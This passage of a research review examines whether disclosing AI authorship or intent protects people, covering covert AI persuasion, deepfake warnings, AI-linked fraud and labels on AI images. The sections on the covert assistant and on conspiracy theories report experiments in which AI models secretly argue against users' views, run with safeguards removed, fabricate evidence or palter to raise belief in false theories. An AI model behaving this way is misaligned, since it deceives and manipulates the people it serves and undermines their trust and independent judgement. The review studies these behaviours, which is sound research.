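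The case for disclosing intent is strongest if messages with hidden purposes change many minds. Velez and colleagues tested this outside a survey by building an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it. After a four-week trial period, they gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them ended the study with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

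The researchers also asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the direction the assistant argued, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

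Participants knew that they were using an AI in a study, and had agreed that they might encounter persuasive material. They did not know that the assistant had instructions to argue about basic income, or on which side. The researchers therefore hid the assistant's purpose but not the AI authorship, and the assistant did not need to make anything up to pursue that purpose.

The two groups did not get the same arguments, so comparing them can't establish that openness makes an argument more persuasive. Four in ten people with the covert assistant never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to steer conversations toward the economy. When the subject came up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while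 some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time they measured their effect. Allowing for the people who never saw an argument doubles the estimated covert effect, but it is still less than a fifth of the open one.

The British experiment is a better test of secrecy, because the same chatbot argued with everyone, and there disclosure halved the effect.

People with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that steered its users harder would risk being caught and losing them. The instructions they gave the assistant were deliberately mild, though, and covered a single issue. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it.

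### Whether people object to AI canvassers

Learning that an AI is involved may change people's view of the campaign even if it does not change their view of the policy. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons each named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

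On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated outreach by an AI a little over half a point less acceptable than outreach by a human, and they thought worse of the organization using the AI. They also rated persuasive outreach less acceptable than informative outreach by about the same amount, whether an AI or a human did it. How much people felt the outreach threatened their freedom to make up their own minds depended much more on its aim than on whether an AI did it. Yet people were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was an AI.

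These people were reacting to a description, not a real conversation. In the later British experiment, where people chatted with an AI, the AI label did not worsen their view of the campaign, presumably because they already knew it was an AI. A campaign that passed its chatbots off as volunteers would still be hiding something many people would hold against it.

### Deception without persuasion

The experiments on AI labels mostly measured what people thought about a policy or a conspiracy theory, not what they believed about the author, so the results don't rule out that hidden AI authorship deceives people. Gallegos and colleagues falsely told some participants that a human policy expert had written GPT-4o's text, and 89.3% of them believed it. On the traditional definition, the researchers had deceived these people, although they told them the truth at the end. The deceived participants'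 opinions of the policy still moved about as far as everyone else's.

If readers would have formed the same opinion whether or not they knew that an AI wrote the message, their false belief about the author did not distort that opinion. A supporter of labels would then have to point to some other harm, such as misplaced trust in a campaign or the loss of a choice about whether to talk to a machine. Most of these experiments could not measure that choice, because they paid people to read the text or required them to chat. Customers who got a sales call could hang up, which may be one reason disclosure made such a difference to them.

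An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects if a label makes some readers more suspicious and others more trusting. Gallegos and colleagues checked whether the effect differed by party, education, age, and experience with AI or the topic, and found a difference only among older people.

A large effect also does not prove that anyone was deceived. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved persuasion in Britain, but people who saw no disclosure did not necessarily hold a false belief about the chatbot. On average, they leaned toward agreeing that they had noticed it trying to persuade them. Many seem to have lacked details rather than been mistaken about its aim, although the chatbot was instructed to keep them ignorant.

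A label that doesn't make a message less persuasive also doesn't protect readers when the message is false. Gallegos and colleagues removed the factual errors from their texts, so the readers who changed their minds did so based on accurate information. If GPT-4o had invented a study and the researchers had left it in, the AI label might have done just as little to stop people from believing it.

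## How false depictions and false facts mislead people

Researchers have tested whether a notice protects people from falsehoods by showing them fakes, disclosing that the material was fake, and measuring what they believed afterward. Psychologists already had reason to doubt that notices would fully work, because false information often continues to influence people's judgments after a clear correction, a finding known as the continued influence effect.

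### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) put the warning before the video. In the first two of their three preregistered experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. The researchers had used software to swap one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and that deepfakes appear to show people doing or saying things they did not. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

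Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labeled "impossible to say". Someone who knows the video is fake and knows nothing else about Carter should answer 0.

The first experiment had 175 participants. The 75 who saw the fake with the warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, and the 100 in the control group rated it at −0.40, a large difference of 0.96 standard deviations. Even the 52 warned participants who agreed afterward that the video was a deepfake rated his guilt at 0.87 on average. More than half of these 52 cited the video's content to explain their verdict.

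The second experiment, with 275 participants, added groups who saw no warning, groups who read only that deepfakes exist, and groups who saw a genuine video of an actor speaking the same lines. In the third experiment, 223 British participants watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confess that someone had seen her eating meat. This time the researchers generated the fake with AI. The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

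| | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, fake video (first experiment) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Carter, fake video (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Carter, genuine video (second experiment) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Palmer, fake video | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Palmer, genuine video | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

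In the control groups, which never heard the confession, the share was 12.0% in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second. The warning about the specific video therefore helped considerably, but many people still relied on a confession that nobody had made. In the second experiment, viewers of the fake who had been warned still rated Carter's guilt 0.60 standard deviations higher than the control group did.

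The general warning lowered ratings of guilt about as much as the specific one, but did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered ratings of guilt for the genuine video. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because these seem to make people doubt everything.

One reason to discount these results somewhat is that Carter does not exist, so participants had no truth about the bribe to get wrong. Some may have treated the video as part of a story, much as moviegoers conclude that a character is a murderer without thinking that anyone died. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion.

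The researchers also excluded people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. Anyone who stopped listening because of the warning would have failed that check, so the exclusions may have removed some of the viewers whom the warning helped most. The warning was also about the video, not the bribe, and someone could fake a confession by an official who really was corrupt.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) avoided two of these problems by keeping every participant in the analysis and adding to their warning that the content was "likely to be false". In each of two experiments, 1,250 British adults read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. All but a control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. The warning lowered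 ratings of his guilt, but in both experiments warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced the video's effect, but even together with the warning it removed only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers who give up the idea that Whittaker was driving have no other driver to put in the story, so they hold on to the only one they were offered. If so, naming the real driver should work better than only withdrawing the accusation, but they did not test this.

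### Harm to a politician whom viewers did not believe guilty

Viewers who already know a politician can compare a fake with what they know. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues, reports a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Some watched a genuine political address, and others watched a doctored video. The American video made Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, seem to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch video made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seem to deliver an extreme speech against immigration.

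Petrova (2026) found in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that most viewers were not fooled by doctored videos of a politician. Viewers found them far less believable than the genuine ones, but their opinion of the politician still dropped, most sharply among those who had liked the politician. A point-by-point fact check made viewers believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's standing. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, with or without a correction. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large the initial damage was.

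Viewers who recognized that the video was fabricated were not deceived, on the traditional definition, but they still thought somewhat less of Pelosi because of something she never said. A notice of fabrication could do little about this, because most viewers had already worked out that the video was fabricated.

In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos hurt the politician's reputation and made people less likely to say they would vote for the politician, but a journalistic fact check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. These scandals were probably easier to believe than Pelosi's supposed sympathy for the rioters. Most people who watched the Pelosi fake didn't believe it, so a fact check had no false belief to correct.

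### Whether video misleads more than text

Much of the law on deepfakes treats video as especially dangerous. Dan's experiment supports this, because the same kinds of scandal did no substantial damage when participants only read about them. But it doesn't support singling out AI, because videos faked with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes.

Others have found little difference in credibility between video and text. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made new deepfakes of public officials with technology companies and a professional actor. Their American participants found these about as credible as the same sort of misinformation in text or audio. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, tested edited videos and deepfakes in separate experiments, and people found neither more believable than other versions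 of the false story. However, Groh and Sankaranarayanan (2024) cite an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Barari and colleagues asked whether people believed the fake, while Dan asked how they felt about its target and how they would vote. The Pelosi experiment suggests that these effects don't always occur together. But that can't be the whole explanation. An Irish experiment described by PsyPost also measured voting intentions, using homemade fakes about two party leaders, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, as video, audio or plain text. The fakes made people less willing to vote for the politician they were about, but video did not consistently do more damage than text.

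Video sometimes does more harm than text, but not always. A rule that covered only pictures and recordings would leave out false written stories that people believed just as readily in several experiments.

Barari and colleagues also found that people often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake when it showed a leading member of their own party in a scandal. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning about the genuine video of Carter reduced the share of viewers who used it to judge him guilty by about 24 percentage points. A politician caught on camera can therefore gain by calling the recording a fake, as can anyone who persuades a platform to label it as one.

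### Invented facts in political conversations

A chatbot arguing for a policy can make up a statistic or a study without depicting anything. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected the largest body of evidence on how such fabrication affects persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants had read in the consent form that they might talk to an AI. The researchers then had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims.

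The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Across different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points out of 100. But claims also tended to be less accurate in the conditions that produced more of them. For instance, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

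The set-ups that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. In these set-ups, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive by telling one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than under the ordinary instruction to give information, but its persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157).

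This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed how much the model fabricated. In a conversation with 20 claims, 2.51 points is one extra inaccurate claim every two conversations. Even if each false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one, the difference would have been hard to detect in an experiment like this. A proper test would compare a model that made up, say, half of its evidence with one that made up none, holding the number of claims constant.

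The researchers also looked for an effect of falsehood across all their conditions. They modeled the average change in opinion in each condition as

change = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims).

An additional accurate claim adds *b*, while an additional inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*, because it counts in both terms. If being false made a claim more persuasive, *c* would be positive, but it was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. The researchers did not vary accuracy independently, so this result is correlational, but it is consistent with inaccuracy being a by-product of including more claims.

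Both results suggest that lying does little to make a model more persuasive about policy, where true facts are available for almost any side, but not that the lies are harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on issues, not whether people believed the individual claims, so someone who came to believe six invented statistics about rail fares but kept the same opinion of the fares would count as unpersuaded.

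### Arguing for conspiracy theories, with and without lies

Fabrication should matter more when few facts support a claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue either for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false.

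The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, which is not a significant difference. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o did almost as well and tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. One participant began 49% sure that the government used chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control people's behavior, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

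In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. In the last experiment, they tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence.

| AI arguing for the conspiracy theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
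| GPT-4o with the instruction to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Instructing the model to be truthful cut the gain in belief by roughly two-thirds, while arguments against the theories stayed about as effective. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without being told to be truthful.

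When the truthful GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary model's. This was another case of paltering, in which the model chose suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. The figure may be too high for conspiracy theories in general, since the model probably kept arguing mainly where it had true facts to work with. The two models were also tested in separate experiments with separately recruited participants. Still, a rule against fabricated events would not have covered most of what persuaded these people.

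Lying more did not make the newer models more persuasive. Among the three models that generally followed instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 told the fewest lies and had the largest effect, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. The truthful conditions differ from the rest in whether the model would make the false case at all.

Participants rated their trust in AI before and after chatting with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. Trust rose more among people the AI had argued into a theory than among people it had argued out of one. Participants also found the AI's arguments stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one.

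Correction worked far better here than it did for the deepfakes. In a second conversation, the AI told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. This correction was specific and could offer another explanation, in that case that the trails are condensation. It also came within minutes, so the result is weak evidence about correcting false beliefs that people have held for months.

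People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After an AI argued for it, the largest rise was 8.8 points, with Claude, and it was not statistically significant. The posts were only an exercise, but the results suggest that some newly persuaded people would keep the theory to themselves.

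### Fraud by voice and video

Outside the laboratory, fabricated events cause the clearest losses through fraud. The FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. According to the FBI announcement reproduced in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, there were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau.

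Most of the money lost to AI-linked fraud, $632 million, went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Romance scams with a link to AI took more than $19 million, and calls that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress took more than $5 million. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the IC3, the FBI's complaint center. A little over $30 million of that, about 1%, had a known link to AI.

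These figures are rough. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned, and the FBI says its count may be too low. The count could also include some complaints that mention AI for another reason, such as a scheme that promised to use AI to trade shares. Impostors, with and without AI, took more than $3.5 billion in 2025 from people who reported to the FTC, which collects complaints separately from the FBI. Even if AI's true share were several times the recorded one, most of this fraud would not have needed AI.

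AI can make a scam more convincing, as a case from Hong Kong shows. In early 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam. But on a video call that followed, the officer and several colleagues looked and sounded right, and the employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or about $25 million. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

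The employee falsely believed that the officer was on the call and that he had ordered the payments. The call was an impersonation and the order was a fabricated event. AI authorship was material because a notice that AI had generated the faces would have exposed the impersonation and stopped the fraud. If the thieves had used actors and makeup, or sent a more convincing email, the employee would still have needed to know that the officer had given no such order. A call to the officer's usual number would have established this whatever tool the thieves had used.

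Cloned-voice calls to families work the same way on a smaller scale. A parent hears their child's voice say there has been an accident and ask for money immediately. The invented accident gives the parent a reason to pay, and the cloned voice makes the story believable.

A fraudster who announced that the voice was artificial would get nothing. One who stays silent risks a penalty for the missing label only if caught, and would then already face prison for the fraud. The extra penalty therefore does little to deter fraudsters, particularly gangs that work from another country. The researchers' warning partly protected the viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's study, but a fraudster's victim can't expect to receive one.

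Someone other than the fraudster would have to provide the notice. The company that supplies the voice-cloning software could mark its output, but a fraudster can switch to software that leaves no mark. The phone company or video service could try to detect fakes during the call, but it would have to decide how sure to be before interrupting a parent who might be talking to their real child.

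## What people infer about truth from an AI label

On social media, platforms rather than deceivers often label AI-made pictures. The usual label describes only how a picture was made, but in most experiments viewers have also treated it as a clue to whether the event shown took place.

People have some reason to infer something about truth from an AI label. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because somebody had to point a camera at the water. Anyone can use AI to make the same picture in dry weather, so learning that AI made it removes that evidence, although there may still have been a flood. A headline about the flood proves little by itself, whoever wrote it. Readers rely on the news organization having checked the story, so AI authorship should matter to them only if they think it makes checking less likely.

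Viewers may also use the label as a statistical clue to whether a post is true. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts, half of them true, and AI images illustrate 50 of the true posts and 150 of the false ones. If the platform labels every AI image, only 50 of the 200 labeled posts are true. A viewer who knows these proportions, but nothing else about a post, should lower their estimate of the chance that it is true from 50% to 25% if it has a label. If it has no label, they should raise their estimate to about 56%, because 450 of the other 800 posts are true.

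This inference improves the viewer's guesses on average but makes some of them worse, because the viewer trusts the 50 true posts with AI images less and the 350 false posts without AI images more. The inference is also less reliable if the viewer misjudges how often AI content is false.

### Process and harm labels on false images

Wittenberg and colleagues tested process labels and harm labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After a short unrelated task, participants said how much they believed the post's claim.

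In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the one between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not. All these effects are fairly small, and many people presumably went on believing what they saw, as with the warnings on deepfake confessions.

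The second experiment tested the two kinds of label separately and together. Some labels described the process, either "edited or digitally altered" or "generated using artificial intelligence". Others warned that the image "could mislead people", and some did both. A control group saw no label. The table shows the change in belief in standard deviations. The researchers published the two figures for combined labels. The other three are approximate, calculated from the averages they reported.

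| | No harm warning | With the warning "could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| No process label | Comparison group | −0.21 |
| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.23 | −0.34 |

Together, the AI label and the harm warning lowered belief by 0.34, less than the roughly 0.44 expected if they had worked independently. The shortfall could be due to chance, but a larger one in ratings of the image's credibility was statistically significant. One likely reason is that someone who already takes "generated using artificial intelligence" as a hint that the post is false learns less from a warning that it could mislead.

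Participants' own ratings are consistent with this. Asked how much a label had helped them understand whether the content was true or false, people in the second experiment rated the plain AI label higher than the plain warning that the image could mislead. In the first experiment, people rated "AI-Generated" a little lower than the other labels, but still somewhat helpful.

The AI label had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share the post. The drop was 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI did reduce willingness to share. People share pictures because they are funny or striking as well as because they believe them, so a process label can correct some beliefs without slowing the spread of a fake. The experiments measured only stated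 intentions to share.

Every image in both experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. The results therefore don't show whether the labels made people better at spotting falsehoods or made them doubt anything labeled.

### Labels on true content

Altay and Gilardi (2024) also tested true content in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, which reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, run in 2023, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false. Each headline appeared either in its original human-written version or as rewritten by ChatGPT. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how likely they would be to share them.

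Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling it as false lowered them by 9.33. People therefore did not equate "AI-generated" with "false". But the AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, so it did not help readers tell them apart. Its effect was also about the same for headlines written by people and by ChatGPT.

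That experiment used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, when few people had much experience of AI writing. Later studies found a similar penalty. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults in 2024. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The note did not change support for the policy, which fits the experiments on persuasive texts, where AI labels barely changed opinions.

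*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labeling the AI images made people less likely to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how people use the label. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged the claims in 24 posts, six for each combination of human-made or AI-made image and true or false claim. The researchers had rewritten false captions to pair AI images with true claims. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For a third group, some AI images lacked the label and some real photographs wrongly carried it.

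The researchers considered three ways labels might work. Labels might remind people to think harder about every post, or only about the labeled ones. Either would have improved people's judgments. Or people might simply take a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

The results mostly fit the third. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but only a little, because most people rejected these claims anyway. People judged them correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Belief in true claims with real photographs did not change.

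To see whether labels helped overall, the researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels. The difference is only just statistically significant.

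This problem is probably smaller outside the experiment. Half of the experiment's AI images accompanied true claims, so the label carried no information about truth, and anyone who relied on it would often be wrong. In ordinary use, realistic AI images probably accompany false claims more often than true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that few news agencies illustrate articles with realistic AI images. If more of them start to, relying on the label will work less well.

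Participants had also been told to look for false claims, so they may have searched harder for clues than someone scrolling through a feed would. Even so, three-quarters of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

### The implied truth effect

When a platform marks some false items, people may more readily believe the false items it missed. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper on fact-checking labels. The usual explanation is that people assume the platform checked everything and found nothing wrong with the rest. The effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

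The version for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, which Wittenberg and colleagues warned about but did not test. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested it in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In the two groups that saw labels, the researchers labeled only three of the six AI images, since no platform is likely to catch them all. They asked participants whether the event in each picture had really happened.

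On a scale from 0 to 100, labels lowered belief in the three labeled images by about 9 points and raised belief in the nine unlabeled ones by 1.9 points. If people had only shifted belief from the labeled images to the unlabeled ones, the rise would have been about 3 points. The smaller rise suggests that labels also made some people warier in general.

In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found evidence that seeing labeled AI images made people more inclined to think that an unlabeled political image was human-made, but also made them more skeptical. The two effects nearly canceled out.

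It also matters which unlabeled images people come to believe more. In the German experiment, belief in real photographs clearly rose, by 2.4 points, which is a benefit. The rise for unlabeled AI images was smaller, at 1.1 points, and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the two increases truly differ, so it neither establishes nor rules out that partial labeling leads people to believe the fakes a platform misses more often. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a more worrying pattern, because the unlabeled posts that gained credibility were false claims illustrated with real photographs. A rule about AI authorship does not cover such miscaptioned or cropped photographs.

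Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines, estimating an increase of 0.04 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11). The top of that interval is a little over 2% of the scale, so an effect as large as the one in Germany would still fit their data. Both results may therefore reflect a small effect. A small effect on every unlabeled fake could still matter on a platform that shows people thousands of posts.

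Pennycook and colleagues also tried marking true headlines as verified, which removed the effect because people no longer had to guess what a missing label meant. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice does something similar for pictures, but it would apply equally to a staged scene and a real one.

### Where the experiments disagree

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that labeling posts as AI-generated lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones. No other study here found this pattern. In spring 2024 they asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all of them in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, basing half on expert advice and half on rumors. Some posts had a red notice above them that read "Attention: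 The content was detected as being generated by AI".

Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made false claims seem objective, because people think of machines as impartial, while correct explanations lost the authority of a human expert. They also point to the more favorable view of AI in China. British and American participants in the Covid debates, by contrast, thought a supposed human was more neutral than an AI. In China, the gain for false posts about food was smaller among people with more negative attitudes to AI, which fits Lin and Zhang's account, but false posts about disease did not show this pattern.

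The experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that the label only made people less sure of their own judgment. Lin and Zhang chose correct posts that test readers had rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Less confident readers would have rated both kinds of post closer to the middle of the scale, which would look as though the label favored false posts.

| | Content | Labeled and false | Labeled and true |
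|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Less credible | Less credible |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Posts with AI images | Less credible | Not tested |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Posts with AI images | Less credible | Not tested |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with images | Less credible | Less credible |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Political images | No effect on perceived truth | No effect on perceived truth |
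| Lin and Zhang | Health posts without images | More credible | Less credible |

Some of the variation comes from differences in medium and wording. A label weakens an image more directly than a headline, because the image was supposed to be the evidence. Blunt wording also has more effect than cautious wording. In the American experiment, "Manipulated" had a clearly larger effect than "AI-Generated". In Germany, a "Misleading" label had no larger effect than an "AI-generated" one, but it also mentioned AI and added only that the post "may be misleading". A similar addition lowered belief by about a further 0.11 standard deviations in the American data, and the German experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

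A label's effect also depends on how believable the post already is, since it can do little to reduce belief in a claim that four in five people already reject. The effect seems to depend, too, on whether people are comparing human and AI writing. In an earlier study of Airbnb profiles by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people trusted "AI-written" profiles less only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of the two.

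None of this explains why Sanderson and colleagues found that people saw less human involvement in labeled images, whether or not AI had made them, but did not think the images any less true. Wittenberg and colleagues and the German team found that labels on similar material reduced belief. People may judge political images by what they already know about the politician, but nobody has tested that explanation against the other results using the same images and questions. The Chinese result also needs repeating with posts that start out equally believable.

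### What readers think "AI-generated" means

A process label can mislead people about the process itself. In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi's second experiment gave some British and American participants one of three definitions of "AI-generated" before they rated headlines. These participants read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it, that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, or that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

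The label lowered ratings about as much for people who read no definition as for people who read the last one. It had no significant effect on the two groups who read that a journalist was involved. Without a definition, people seem to assume that AI did everything. The label therefore reduced trust partly because people held a false belief about how the article was made, one that doesn't match how most newsrooms use AI. In Britain, Wang and colleagues similarly found a smaller penalty among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and how publishers use it.

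In a survey by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe, people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A platform that labels a harmless picture "Manipulated" therefore implies that its maker meant to deceive people. This implication may be why "Manipulated" lowered belief more, and it makes the word a poor choice for a label that software applies automatically.

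Soon after Meta began applying its "Made with AI" label in May 2024, photographers complained that it was appearing on their real photographs. This could happen because editing software can write the markers that Meta looked for into a file. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports a test by the photography site PetaPixel in which altering a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's AI tool triggered the label. A Meta case study published by Partnership on AI confirms that the company was labeling content with only minor AI edits.

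Suppose a photographer covers a real flood and uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the sky. Using the tool was enough to trigger Meta's "Made with AI" label, which implied that AI had made the picture. A viewer who assumes that AI did everything will conclude that there was no camera, and may then conclude that there was no flood. The second conclusion is the harmful one, and Meta could defend the label that led to it only by reading "with" very loosely.

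Publishers can lose trust when readers believe a picture is AI-made, even without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who believed this about the picture they saw rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic, and labels did little to correct these mistakes. The study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so some of the gap may reflect existing distrust of the outlet.

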